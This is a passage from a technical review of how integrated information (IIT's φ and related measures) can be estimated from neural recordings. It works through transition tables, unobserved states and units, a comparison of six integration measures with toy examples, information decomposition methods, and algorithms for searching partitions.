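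Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, proposed another repair, working with whole future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation must at some point follow one part of the system while assuming nothing about the present state of another. If the dynamics also depend on the past, assigning probabilities to that other part's present state doesn't determine what happens next.

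The remaining options would change the theory more. Barrett and Mediano suspect that the only solution may be to define integrated information using only the structure of a system's state at a single instant. They concede that the theory would then be less about mechanisms. They also mention Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, an existing measure of a system's unpredictability that is defined as a maximum over grains. It is well defined for systems whose long-run statistics are the same wherever they start. They offer it as something to build on and don't derive a measure of integration from it.

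The one-step table is still in use despite this. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), a recent reformulation of IIT, models a system as a chain in which each state depends only on the one before it. The problem is easy to overlook when working from a recording, because counting transitions always produces a table. If the system has memory, that table is an average over the histories that happened to occur in that recording, and another recording may produce a different table.

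### From signals to a table

The first step in the reconstruction is to turn each signal into a sequence of discrete states. The standard software for IIT calculations, as described in *PyPhi* (2017), accepted only units with two states, so an analyst using it had to reduce every signal to on and off. There are many rules for doing this. One calls a signal "on" when it is above its average, and another when it is rising. For a smooth regular wave, these two rules disagree half the time. *Distinct weak antisymmetric interactions shape human brain functions as probability fluxes* (2025), which builds transition tables from brain recordings for a different purpose, uses three such rules. Whichever rule the analyst picks, the analyst assumes that the details it discards don't affect what the system does next.

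The analyst then fixes a time step and counts how often each state follows another. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), for example, the experimenters electrically stimulated networks of living neurons and analysed the activity from 10 to 300 milliseconds after each pulse. They averaged the signal over short windows and counted the transitions between adjacent windows, using about 192 trials for each table.

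With 10-millisecond windows, for example, this procedure would yield 271 transitions per trial. But a new window starts every millisecond, so each transition shares 19 of its 20 milliseconds of data with the next one. Only 14 transitions would fit into the trial without overlapping. The count of 271 therefore greatly overstates how much data supports the table.

To estimate one entry, the analyst divides the number of times one state led to another by the number of visits to the first. This assumes that the rule stays fixed for the whole recording. Brains tire and learn, so the assumption is less likely to hold over a long recording, but a short one includes few visits to each state. Pooling people also assumes that they share the same rule. The 2025 study of brain recordings combines all the scans and subjects for a given task into one matrix. A pooled table may be fine for studying how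 activity typically moves between states, but φ is defined for one system in one state, and the table may not describe any of the brains that went into it.

The assumption that units update independently, given the previous state, can hold at one sampling interval and fail at another. Suppose units A and B both copy a third unit, C, which is set by a fresh coin toss at every update. If the analyst records every update, the assumption holds, because C's recorded state determines the next states of both A and B. If the analyst records every second update, A and B both copy a toss that happened between recordings. They always match, but the previous recording doesn't predict their state. A table built on independent updating would give them a 50% chance of disagreeing.

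When all these conditions are met, the record includes every unit that matters, and the system visits every state often enough, counting gives the same table as intervention, because nothing outside the record can make two units rise and fall together. The last condition is hard to meet. Twenty binary units have 1,048,576 states, but a ten-minute recording sampled every millisecond contains only 600,000 readings. Even if the system never repeated a state, the recording would miss more than 40 per cent of the table's rows.

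### States that never occur

Real systems often return to the same states. *Recurrence Resonance* (2024), a study of simulated recurrent networks, saves computer memory by storing only the states that a network visits, which can be a small fraction of the total if the network settles into a repeating pattern. The study can ignore the rest of the transition table because it needs only the observed frequencies, but IIT requires the full table because it gives every state equal weight. *PyPhi* justifies the equal weights as a way to capture direct causal relationships over a single step without confounding factors.

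For a brain, equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on states that never happen. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, notes that typical neurons would then be firing about half the time, which is more extreme than anything in an epileptic seizure. For example, suppose 20 neurons are each active in 5 per cent of time steps, independently of one another. Six or more would be active together only about once in 3,000 steps, but such states make up 98 per cent of the rows in the table. The value of φ would therefore depend almost entirely on rows for which the recording contains almost no evidence.

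The analyst has to fill in the rows for states that never appear in the recording. For example, if two units copy each other and start in the state (0, 1), the recording only alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rows for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are left blank, and the result depends on how the analyst handles them.

| What the analyst does about 0, 0 and 1, 1 | Whole-minus-sum measure |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the pair would stay as it is | 2 bits |
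| Assumes that both units would flip | 0 bits |
| Makes every next state equally likely | 0.43 bits |
| Leaves them out and weights only the visited states | −1 bit |

The first three values give all four states equal weight. Assuming that the pair would stay as it is happens to be correct here, and gives the 2 bits that an experimenter would find by setting the units. Assuming that both units would flip describes the unconnected pair with the same record, whose units each invert their own state.

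In the last row of the table, the analyst uses only the record. The pair is in state 0, 1 half the time and 1, 0 the other half, and its present state determines its next one, so the whole has 1 bit of mutual information. A and B each always flip, so each unit's present state also determines its own next state, which gives 1 bit per unit. The measure is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, which is negative because it subtracts the same bit once for each unit. The inverters also score −1 on this record, so the analyst can't tell from the score which wiring produced the record.

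Each unit could go to 0 or to 1 from each of the two unvisited states, so 16 deterministic networks, including the copiers and the inverters, fit the record no matter how long it is. With equal weights, their values range from 0 to 2 bits, the entire range of the measure for two binary units.

A little noise makes passive recording far more useful. If each copy is right 99 per cent of the time, exactly one of the two units makes a mistake about once in 50 steps, which moves the pair out of its alternation and into 0, 0 or 1, 1. A recording of 20 steps will probably still look like pure alternation, but one of several thousand steps will contain many visits to all four states. If both units are fully recorded, the analyst can then recover the right table. A longer recording can therefore sometimes fill the blank rows. But a large system has too many states for any practical recording to cover,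 so the missing rows have to come from a model of how the units behave.

### Units missing from the record

Most brain recordings leave out nearly all of the brain's neurons. When one unit is missing from the record of He and colleagues' four-unit parity network, the same data fit values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. This is because the transition table gives the probability of any next state, given the present state, as the product of four factors, one for each unit. If unit 4 is not recorded, the analyst sees only the sum over its two possible next states, in which its factor adds up to 1. One-step data therefore contain no information about unit 4's reliability, whatever starting states the experimenter chooses.

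φ still depends on that reliability. With the three recorded units each correct about 82 per cent of the time, φ is 0 if unit 4 answers at random and reaches 1.13 bits if unit 4 is exactly as reliable as the others. He and colleagues prove that any method for producing 95 per cent intervals that really do contain the true value 95 per cent of the time must then give intervals at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials one runs. Since φ for four units can't exceed 1.21 bits, such an interval excludes very little.

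This figure comes from an unusually bad case. The peak of 1.13 bits occurs only when all four units have exactly the same reliability, and it depends on how IIT breaks ties between cuts. If unit 4 doesn't quite match the other three, the minimum width is 0.94 bits. If the three recorded units have reliabilities of 78, 80 and 83 per cent and there are no ties, the minimum width drops to 0.30 bits, which is still more than the value of φ when unit 4 is right 85 per cent of the time (0.28 bits).

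Recording two updates in a row makes the missing unit detectable, because its state after the first update affects the others at the second, but the effect is small. When He and colleagues lowered unit 4's reliability by about 3 percentage points, only two outcomes changed in probability, all three recorded units being on and all three being off. One rose by 0.8 of a percentage point and the other fell by the same amount.

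If two units of a five-unit parity network are missing from the recording, even an endless recording cannot determine φ. Writing "off" as +1 and "on" as −1 again turns parity into multiplication, so the missing units affect the recorded ones only through the product of their signs. Call a unit's fidelity 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that it is right. The missing units' errors also multiply, so only the product of their fidelities can be recovered from the recording. For example, missing units that are right 70 and 90 per cent of the time have fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8, while units that are right 75 and 82 per cent of the time have fidelities of 0.5 and 0.64. Both pairs multiply to 0.32, so they give identical recordings of any length, which leaves about a third of φ undetermined.

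A single intervention that sets one of the missing units to a chosen state removes the ambiguity. It overwrites the error that unit has just made, so the next reading of the recorded units reflects only the other missing unit's error. In the example, the probability of some outcome then differs between the two networks by up to 1.8 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes many trials, but without the intervention no number of trials could distinguish the networks.

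The proof covers only networks in which every unit computes the parity of all the others, from a known starting state. Brain tissue is unlikely to have this symmetry. The practical difficulty may also be worse in brain tissue, because He and colleagues had to know the wiring in advance to work out which combination of parameters cannot be recovered from the recording.

### Two attempts to do without the full table

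In *Computing Integrated Information*, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) wanted a version of IIT that researchers could apply to brain data without perturbing the system. They start from the joint distribution over two adjacent moments, which gives the probability of each pair of present and next states. To cut the system, they split the variables into two groups and multiply the groups' separate distributions as if the groups were independent. The official procedure for IIT 3.0 reaches the same distributions in more steps. It sets the units to every possible state and adds imaginary "virtual" units so that shared inputs don't create correlations. On the three-gate example from the IIT 3.0 paper, Krohn and Ostwald get the same integrated information as the official procedure for every subset of gates.

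The method is attractive because statisticians already know how to fit joint distributions to data. It also seems better suited to continuous signals, since nobody can put a system into infinitely many states one by one. But Krohn and Ostwald don't use the joint distribution exactly as observed. They combine the transition probabilities with a uniform distribution over present states, as IIT does, so they still need a probability for what follows a state that never occurred. They acknowledge that perturbation has the advantage here. For the alternating record, their formula needs the same two missing rows, and the model the analyst fits to supply them will determine the result.

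Using the observed frequencies throughout, as Barrett and Seth did, avoids the blanks but can make the result depend on where the system started. The copiers score −1 bit on the whole-minus-sum measure if they start in state (0, 1). With the same wiring, they score 0 if they start in (0, 0), because they stay there.

In *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying*, Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2019) replace the transition table with a short program to avoid listing every state of a large network. They query a system with inputs, look for simple rules that reproduce its outputs, and use these rules to calculate the probabilities that IIT would otherwise take from the table. They otherwise follow IIT 3.0, and report that their measure gives the same results as the original.

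The method is based on the idea that if the parts of a system are closely related, one can describe some of them in terms of others, so a short program can generate the whole. A small change to a short program also has large effects. The paper compares a file of 100 random letters with a file that repeats the letter *e* 100 times. Changing two characters of the random file affects only those two characters. The repetitive file comes from a very short program, and changing two characters of that program can make it produce 500 copies of *a* instead.

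Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want highly integrated systems to be compressible and sensitive to change, but they also want trivially simple systems to score low. These aims are in tension for a file that repeats a single letter, which is about as compressible and as simple as a file can be.

The method cannot guarantee accuracy, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for every object. Finding a program that produces the object gives only an upper bound on that length. The difference between two such bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

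The method also does not solve the problem of access. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that they can query their systems exhaustively because they already know how every node operates. Given only a recording, a preference for short programs may not identify the right wiring. For example, "swap the two units" and "flip both units" each generate the full alternating record, and which is shorter depends on the programming language.

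## Choosing a measure that can be computed from recordings

Most researchers who work from recordings use a formula that needs only the observed frequencies, rather than trying to complete the transition table. Half a dozen such formulas are in common use. All are meant to measure what a whole does beyond its separate parts, but the same recording can score zero on one and high on another.

These measures derive from neural complexity, which Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1994. For each group size, it averages the mutual information between a group of units and the rest of the system, then adds up the averages. The result is high when the units share a lot of information without all doing the same thing. But it uses activity from a single moment, so it can't show whether the system's present state affects its next one.

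The later measures compare two moments, and most of them are derived from the Φ of IIT 2.0. *Measuring Integrated Information* explains why this one quantity led to several. An analyst can calculate it as either the information about the past lost by considering the parts separately or the uncertainty about the past gained by doing so. The two calculations give the same result when all states have equal weight, but with observed frequencies they differ by the information that the parts share at any one moment. That shared information is rarely zero in a brain, so each calculation became a separate measure.

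### Two pairs of noisy signals

Brain recordings are mostly continuous, and the usual shortcut is to assume that the signals are jointly Gaussian. This means that each signal follows a bell curve and that all relations between signals are linear. The variances and covariances then contain everything the analyst needs. The information that one set of signals gives about another is

½ log₂(*V* / *v*)

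where *V* is the spread of the signals to be predicted and *v* is the spread that remains after the prediction. For one signal, the spread is its variance. For two signals with the same variance *s* and a correlation of *r*, it is *s*²(1 − *r*²), the determinant of their covariance matrix.

Two small examples, each with two units, A and B, show how the measures differ. In the coupled pair, each unit's next value is half of the other's present value plus noise. The noise has a variance of 1 and is independent for the two units. In the uncoupled pair, each unit's next value is half of its own present value plus noise with the same variance. Neither unit affects the other, but their noise has a correlation of 0.8, as it might if an unrecorded third unit drove both.

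In both pairs, every unit settles at a variance of 4/3, because a quarter of the variance carries over at each step and the noise adds 1. The coupled pair's spread is 16/9 before prediction and 1 after, so its present state gives ½ log₂(16/9), or 0.415 bits, about its next state. In the uncoupled pair, the shared noise multiplies both spreads by 0.36. Their ratio is unchanged, so the total is again 0.415 bits. Any difference in the scores therefore comes from how a measure handles the parts.

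In the formulas below, *X* and *X*′ are the present and next states of the whole system, *M*ₖ and *M*ₖ′ are the present and next states of part *k*, and *I* is mutual information.

### Whole-minus-sum and stochastic interaction

Written as a formula, the whole-minus-sum measure that Barrett and Seth proposed in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* is

Φ_E = *I*(*X*; *X*′) − Σ *I*(*M*ₖ; *M*ₖ′)

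In the coupled pair, neither unit's present value gives any information about its own next value, so nothing is subtracted and the score is 0.415 bits. In the uncoupled pair, each unit's present value gives 0.208 bits about its own next value. Subtracting both amounts from the total leaves a score of 0.

Estimating Φ_E for signals that are not Gaussian takes a lot of data, so Barrett and Seth also proposed Φ_AR (AR for autoregressive). The analyst fits linear predictions for the whole and for each part, then puts the sizes of the prediction errors into the Gaussian formula. Φ_AR equals Φ_E when the signals are Gaussian. It is still easy to calculate for other signals, but then it measures only how much better the whole is than the parts at linear prediction. For example, if a unit switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, no linear prediction from those inputs is more accurate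 than guessing the average, so Φ_AR does not detect the dependence.

The best-known defect of the whole-minus-sum measures is that they can be negative. *Measuring Integrated Information* therefore recommends reading Φ_E as a balance. A positive value shows that the whole predicts more than the parts do separately, but a zero or negative value doesn't rule this out.

Stochastic interaction, which the mathematician Nihat Ay introduced, is the version based on uncertainty. With *H* for entropy, it is

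Φ̃ = Σ *H*(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ′) − *H*(*X* | *X*′)

or the uncertainty that remains about each part's earlier state given its later one, added up, minus the same quantity for the whole. It can't be negative, because it equals Φ_E plus the information that the parts share at one moment. That addition also causes its main problem. The coupled pair scores 0.415 bits, as before. In the uncoupled pair, the units share 0.737 bits at any one moment, so Φ̃ is 0.737 bits. The pair with no connection gets the higher score.

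Correlated noise is common in practice. Electrodes that share a reference, for example, all pick up the noise it adds. As the correlation of the noise approaches 1, stochastic interaction grows without limit, even though the total information from one moment to the next stays the same.

Φ_E gave the right answer for the uncoupled pair only because its two units depend equally strongly on their own past values. If A still depends on its past with a weight of 0.5 but B is pure noise, with the same noise correlation of 0.8, the whole gives 0.473 bits and the parts give 0.208. Φ_E is then 0.265 bits, although the units are still unconnected. It is positive because A's noise can be calculated from its earlier and later values, and that noise is correlated with B's.

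### Measures that compare the system with a cut version

Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues proposed Φ* in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*. Imagine someone who tries to work out the system's earlier state from its later one, using a model in which each part depends only on its own past. *I*\* is the most information they can get in this way, and

Φ* = *I*(*X*; *X*′) − *I*\*

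The formula for *I*\* contains an exponent that in effect controls how heavily the guesser relies on the model, and the analyst searches for the value that gives the most information. In the coupled pair, the restricted model is useless, so *I*\* is 0 and Φ* is 0.415 bits. In the uncoupled pair, the model has the right connections but treats the noise as independent. This mistake reduces the usable information to 0.260 bits and leaves a Φ* of 0.155 bits. A shared driver can therefore make Φ* positive, as it can stochastic interaction, but the value is much smaller. *Measuring Integrated Information* corrects an error in the original Gaussian formula, so its version is the one to use in new code.

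Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, avoids this by removing only the connections. The analyst considers every model *Q* in which each part's next state depends on that part's present state alone, and finds the one closest to the real system *P*:

Φ_G = min *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log₂(*P*/*Q*) over the system's actual distribution *P*. The parts of *Q* may still be correlated at any one moment. The uncoupled pair already satisfies the condition, so its Φ_G is 0, even if the two units have different self-weights. The drawback is that Φ_G has no known formula, even for Gaussian signals, so the analyst has to find the closest model numerically.

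### Synergy and information transfer

Integrated synergy, ψ, subtracts everything that the parts, consulted separately, give about the next state of the whole system:

ψ = *I*(*X*; *X*′) − *I*∪(*M*₁, *M*₂; *X*′)

The term *I*∪ is the union information, which should count information only once if both parts provide it and include both amounts if the parts provide different information. These cases are hard to tell apart. For Gaussian signals, *Measuring Integrated Information* sets the union equal to the larger of the two amounts, which treats everything the less informative part provides as a repetition.

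This rule gives wrong results for very simple systems. In the coupled pair, A gives 0.208 bits about B's next value, and B gives 0.208 bits about A's. The rule counts these two different pieces of information only once, so ψ is 0.208 bits. The uncoupled pair gets the same score, as do two units with no connection or shared noise, each of which depends on its own previous value with a weight of 0.5. The same paper's definition for discrete data, applied to these signals, correctly finds no synergy in the coupled pair or the fully independent one, so the fault lies in the Gaussian rule rather than in the idea of measuring synergy.

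Causal density doesn't use a cut. It is the average, over all ordered pairs of units, of the transfer entropy from one unit to another:

CD = average of *I*(*Xᵢ*; *Xⱼ*′ | all other present values, including *Xⱼ*)

Each term is the information that unit *i* adds about unit *j*'s next value when the present values of all the other recorded units, including *j*, are already known. The coupled pair has 0.208 bits in each direction, so its average is 0.208 bits, while the uncoupled pair's average is 0. Adding units that don't interact with any others lowers the average.

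The table gives the main properties of the six measures. The fifth column describes two units, each affecting itself and the other with a weight of 0.4, as the noise they receive becomes more alike.

| Measure | Coupled / uncoupled pair (bits) | Can it be negative? | Is it limited by the total information? | Effect of more shared noise | Calculation for Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum, Φ_E | 0.415 / 0 | Yes | Yes | Falls below zero | Direct formula |
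| Stochastic interaction, Φ̃ | 0.415 / 0.737 | No | No | Rises without limit | Direct formula |
| Decoder-based, Φ* | 0.415 / 0.155 | No | Yes | Falls to zero | Search over one number |
| Geometric, Φ_G | 0.415 / 0 | No | Yes | None | Numerical optimisation |
| Integrated synergy, ψ | 0.208 / 0.208 | No | Yes | Falls to zero | Direct formula, given the rule above |
| Causal density, CD | 0.208 / 0 | No | Yes | Falls to zero | Direct formula |

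*Measuring Integrated Information* also lists stochastic interaction as sensitive to rescaling, such as a switch from volts to millivolts, but this seems to be a mistake for a fixed cut. The scale factors cancel, as they must if the measure is a sum of Φ_E and a mutual information. The units can matter only when the analyst uses entropies to choose the cut.

Whole-minus-sum, stochastic interaction and Φ_G also give the same value when the recording runs backwards. This makes them awkward stand-ins for a theory about causes, since causes come before their effects.

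In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark classified these measures by how they build a product of separate distributions for the parts, which distributions they compare, and which distance they use. Φ_G and ψ fall outside the scheme because neither is a distance from such a product. The scheme allows 420 combinations, which Tegmark reduced to a few using a list of desirable properties. His shortlist includes stochastic interaction and transfer entropy, but which properties are desirable depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

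### Splitting the information into sixteen pieces

The measures disagree partly because "integration" covers several different things. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues separate them with a method called ΦID. It builds on an earlier method that divides the information two sources provide about a target into four parts: redundant information available from either source, unique information available only from the first, unique information available only from the second, and synergistic information available only from both together.

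ΦID applies this division to both the present and the next state. Information can take any of the four forms at each time, which makes sixteen pieces. If A's state moves to B, information unique to A becomes unique to B. If only the combination of A and B determines A's next state, synergistic information becomes unique to A.

Mediano and colleagues illustrate this with three systems of two binary units, each starting from fair coin flips:

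- In the copying system, B takes A's present value and A gets a new coin flip.
- In the XOR system, A switches on if exactly one of the units is on now, and B gets a new coin flip.
- In the parity-preserving system, the next state is random except that the number of units that are on stays odd or stays even.

All three systems score 1 bit on the whole-minus-sum measure, but that bit is a different part of the information in each system. Integrated synergy is 0 for the copying system because A alone provides the whole bit. Φ_G and causal density are 0 for the parity-preserving system because neither unit's next state, taken by itself, depends on anything in the present. Only the XOR system scores above 0 on all four measures.

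The decomposition also explains negative values, such as the −1 bit for the copying pair that alternated between (0, 1) and (1, 0). They come from doubly redundant information, which both units carry now and both still carry at the next step. The total includes this information once, but the whole-minus-sum measure subtracts it twice.

Mediano and colleagues correct this by adding the doubly redundant piece back once. The corrected measure, Φ_R, contains every piece with synergy at either end, plus the information that moves from one unit to the other. The alternating record then scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. In a simulation of whole-brain activity, the correction turned a dip in measured integration into a peak.

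But adding the redundancy back makes Φ_R sensitive to shared noise. For the uncoupled pair, Φ_E was 0 because redundancy and synergy cancelled out. Each unit's present value gives 0.208 bits of information about its own next value and, through the correlation, 0.126 bits about the other's. The rule that takes the smallest of these amounts as the redundancy gives a double redundancy of 0.126 bits, so Φ_R is 0.126 bits even though the units are not connected.

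Causal density also has a counting problem, because synergistic information that becomes redundant at the next step contributes to the transfer entropy in both directions. The sum of the two transfer entropies can therefore exceed the total information, though their average can't. The name "transfer entropy" is also misleading, because only one of its four components is information moving from one unit to the other.

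### Why nobody agrees on redundancy

To calculate sixteen unknown pieces, the analyst needs sixteen equations. Nine come from the ordinary mutual information between A, B or both now and A, B or both at the next step. Another six come from a definition of redundancy for a single target, applied in both directions of time. The last requires a definition of redundancy that is present at both moments. Shannon's information theory supplies only the first nine, so the other seven depend on how the analyst defines redundancy.

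Researchers have proposed many definitions of redundancy. The minimum rule, which sets the redundancy to the smallest amount of information that any source provides, is easy to calculate for Gaussian signals. But it compares only amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about, which is why it gave synergy between two unrelated units. Another definition, common change in surprisal, counts information as shared only if learning either source's value would change the target's probability in the same direction. A third, usually called BROJA after its authors' initials, minimizes the total information while preserving each source's own relation to the target.

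Mediano and colleagues ran their numerical examples with common change in surprisal and report that all the results also hold under the minimum rule. The definitions can still disagree on other systems, and there is no consensus on which to prefer. A reported value of ψ, Φ_R or any single ΦID piece is therefore incomplete without the definition used to compute it.

### A measure for larger systems

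The number of pieces in ΦID grows so fast with the number of units that a full decomposition soon becomes impractical. Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, avoid this by splitting the total into just two amounts. They consider every imaginary system in which each present unit has the same relation to each next unit as in the real one, while everything else is free to vary. The smallest total information among these systems, called W-information, is the part that pairwise relations can account for. The remainder is M-information:

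*M* = *I*(*X*; *X*′) − min *I*_Q(*X*; *X*′)

For Gaussian signals, Liardi and colleagues prove that this search has a single best answer that standard optimisation software can find. They then tested the method on systems where they knew what to expect. When units copied themselves or passed their values to each other, M-information was close to zero. In a Gaussian version of the XOR system, nearly all the information was M-information. With about 1,000 samples, the error in W-information stayed within what they consider an acceptable range even for their larger systems, and with 10,000 it was below 1 per cent for every system size they tried. The relative error in M-information could be much larger when W-information makes up most of the total.

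They also tried a standard nonlinear model of interacting excitatory and inhibitory neurons. M-information was highest where the model produced sustained oscillations. This is a weaker test than the others because nobody knows the correct value for that model.

M-information measures something different from most of the measures above. It is 0 for the coupled pair, because pairwise relations fully account for that pair, even though Φ_E, Φ* and Φ_G are all 0.415 bits. For the uncoupled pair, it is about 0.10 bits. Someone who used M-information to look for connections between units would therefore mistake the uncoupled pair for the coupled one. Liardi and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. When the noise was strongly correlated, M-information was highest for pairs with uneven weights, including those in which each unit mainly followed itself.

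Treating M-information as equal to the higher-order part assumes that, for any system, there is another with the same pairwise relations and no higher-order information. Nobody has proved this in general, and if it is false, M-information is only a lower bound on the higher-order part. The software also considers only Gaussian alternatives, so it can miss a non-Gaussian one with less total information.

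The same paper uses W-information to supply ΦID's missing equation. It sets the sum of the nine pieces without synergy at either end equal to W-information, and defines redundancy using BROJA. In toy systems built to contain mainly one piece, the method assigned most of the information to that piece. This adds another version of ΦID but doesn't settle which is correct.

### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

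Until recently, applying ΦID to continuous signals required assuming that the signals were Gaussian. *DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise from data. The network learns the distribution of the next state with and without knowledge of the present state, and the difference between these distributions gives the mutual information between the two states. Different parts of the data are hidden during training so that a single network learns all nine quantities ΦID needs. The minimum rule then turns them into sixteen pieces.

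Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested the estimates on simulated Gaussian systems whose true values they could calculate. They trained the network on 100,000 time points. Its average error on the nine quantities was about 0.01 with one signal on each side of the cut, and between 0.058 and 0.079 with ten. Four established estimators, which each had to be trained or run nine times, did worse on average at every size. Because the method is meant for non-Gaussian signals, the researchers also tested it on signals they had distorted to be non-Gaussian in ways that leave the true values unchanged.

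Some pieces are also harder to estimate than others. Under the minimum rule, the doubly redundant piece depends on only one of the nine estimates, whereas the piece that is synergistic at both moments combines either four or six, along with all their errors. In the tests with one signal on each side, the average error was about 0.001 for the redundant piece and between 0.018 and 0.036 for the synergistic one. The larger error is unfortunate because the synergistic piece is information that belongs to the whole both now and at the next step, which is what many people mean by integration.

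Both ΦID papers analysed recordings of breathing and heartbeat from the same public database. Mediano and colleagues found that the transfer entropy from breathing to heart rate was mostly synergistic information that becomes unique to one signal, while Galeano Muñoz and colleagues found that it was mostly synergistic information that becomes redundant. The choice of redundancy rule doesn't obviously explain the difference, since the earlier paper reports the same findings under the minimum rule. The difference may come from the estimators or from how each group prepared the signals. Both groups found that transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart than in the other direction, so that result looks more secure than either group's breakdown of the transfer entropy.

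### Matching the measure to the recording

Causal density and Φ_G are the best measures to start with when testing whether recorded parts influence each other. Both are zero when each unit depends only on its own past, even if the units' noise is strongly correlated. Causal density is easier to calculate, and software for it already exists. Φ_G is better for questions about a particular cut. Neither can detect a system like the parity-preserving one, so an analyst who suspects that kind of organisation should add a measure of synergy.

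*Measuring Integrated Information* instead recommends causal density, ψ and Φ*, because in simulated networks all three rose with connection strength and fell when the units became too alike. This criterion is sensible for measuring a balance between unity and variety, but it does less to prevent mistaking a common driver for a connection, since ψ and Φ* are both positive for the uncoupled pair.

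Whole-minus-sum measures suit small systems where the analyst wants a quick answer and can interpret the sign carefully. A positive value means the whole predicts better than its parts, although shared noise may be the reason. Stochastic interaction is safe to use only where the analyst knows the units receive independent noise, as in a simulation.

For recordings of many channels with about 1,000 time points or more, M-information is the most practical measure of synergy. ΦID is more informative when the system divides naturally into two groups, such as the two hemispheres, and the analyst wants to know what kind of integration links them. Running ΦID with at least two definitions of redundancy is worthwhile, because a finding that appears under only one depends as much on the definition as on the brain.

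The choice also depends on the type of signal. If the units have only a few states and the recording is long, counting how often each state occurs gives the probabilities without a Gaussian assumption. Brain scans usually provide a few hundred time points, which is enough to estimate covariances between a handful of regions but far fewer than the 100,000 points used to test the diffusion-based estimator. That estimator is better suited to long electrical recordings. Φ_AR can be used for shorter, non-Gaussian signals if linear prediction is good enough for the purpose.

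With any measure, it helps to report the total information and the average correlation between units alongside the result. If integration and total information fall by the same proportion in one condition, the system may simply have become less predictable.

None of these measures can rule out a hidden driver that affects one unit before another. If an unrecorded unit affects A now and B one step later, A's present value will predict B's next value as it would if A really affected B, and causal density and Φ_G will both be positive. Recording the driver and including enough of its past in the analysis removes the false connection from causal density.

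## Searching for the weakest cut and putting error bars on the result

There is only one way to divide a pair of units, but with more units the analyst has to find the weakest cut before reporting a value. There are 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 ways to split *n* units into two groups, which is 7 for four units and 524,287 for twenty. IIT 4.0 also allows cuts into three or more parts, and each part can lose its incoming connections, its outgoing connections or both. He et al. count 22 different cuts of this kind for three units, 150 for four and 1,061 for five.

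Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, timed a search through every two-way cut of simulated Gaussian signals, with stochastic interaction as the measure. Their fitted curve implies a search time of about three minutes for 20 units, 2,000 years for 50, and far longer than the age of the universe for 100. To find the most integrated part of a system, an analyst has to repeat the search for every subset of two or more units, and 20 units have more than a million such subsets.

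### Comparing cuts of different sizes

Small cuts tend to lose less information than large ones. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, object that the weakest cut may therefore isolate one unit, which is unlikely to reflect how a brain integrates information. To normalise the loss, or correct it for the size of the cut, IIT 4.0 divides it by the number of connections cut. IIT 2.0 divided it by the entropy of the part with the lower entropy.

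Normalising can change both which cut is chosen as the weakest and what value is reported. Suppose four binary units are independent at any one moment and each is on half the time. Suppose also that isolating one unit loses 0.5 bits and splitting the four into pairs loses 0.8 bits. Without normalising, the analyst chooses the first cut and reports 0.5 bits. Normalising divides each loss by the entropy of the smaller part, which is 1 bit for the first cut and 2 bits for the second, so the normalised losses are 0.5 and 0.4. The analyst then chooses the split into pairs and reports its loss before normalising, 0.8 bits.

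Entropy is a poor divisor for continuous signals because it depends on the units of measurement. A Gaussian signal with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts has an entropy of 6.4 bits when expressed in microvolts and −13.6 bits when expressed in volts. Dividing by a negative number can make the search select the cut with the greatest loss. Dividing instead by the number of connections that could cross the cut avoids this, but Kitazono and colleagues consider whether and how to normalise an open question.

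### Faster searches

An exact search can be fast if the measure is submodular. Let *f*(*S*) be the loss from separating a group *S* from the rest. The measure is submodular if adding a unit *u* to a small group raises the loss at least as much as adding it to any larger group that contains the small one:

*f*(*S* ∪ {*u*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*u*}) − *f*(*T*)

for every *T* that contains *S* but not *u*. If *f* also gives the same value for a group and for its complement, Queyranne's algorithm finds the weakest two-way cut without trying them all. It puts the units in an order such that, among all cuts separating the last two, the best is the one that isolates the last unit. It records that cut and merges the two units, since any better cut must keep them together. It then repeats the process with one unit fewer, and the best cut on record at the end is the answer. For twenty units this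 takes 2,679 evaluations of the measure instead of 524,287.

*Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) shows that the mutual information between two parts meets both conditions. Kitazono and colleagues compute this measure from the parts' states at both moments, so it includes everything the parts have in common, even shared noise. This version gives 0.415 bits for the coupled pair of the previous section and 1.47 bits for the uncoupled pair. The search is therefore guaranteed to give an exact answer, but the measure is even worse than stochastic interaction at distinguishing a connection from a common driver.

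Kitazono and colleagues also tested the algorithm on stochastic interaction and Φ_G, although neither is submodular. In simulated networks of 14 units, small enough to check every cut, it always found the weakest cut for stochastic interaction. For Φ_G, it found the weakest cut every time in randomly wired networks and 97 per cent of the time in networks made of two unconnected halves. When it failed, it chose the second- or third-best of all possible cuts, isolating a single unit and returning a positive Φ_G. The correct cut ran between the halves and had a Φ_G of 0, so the error made a system that was not integrated appear integrated.

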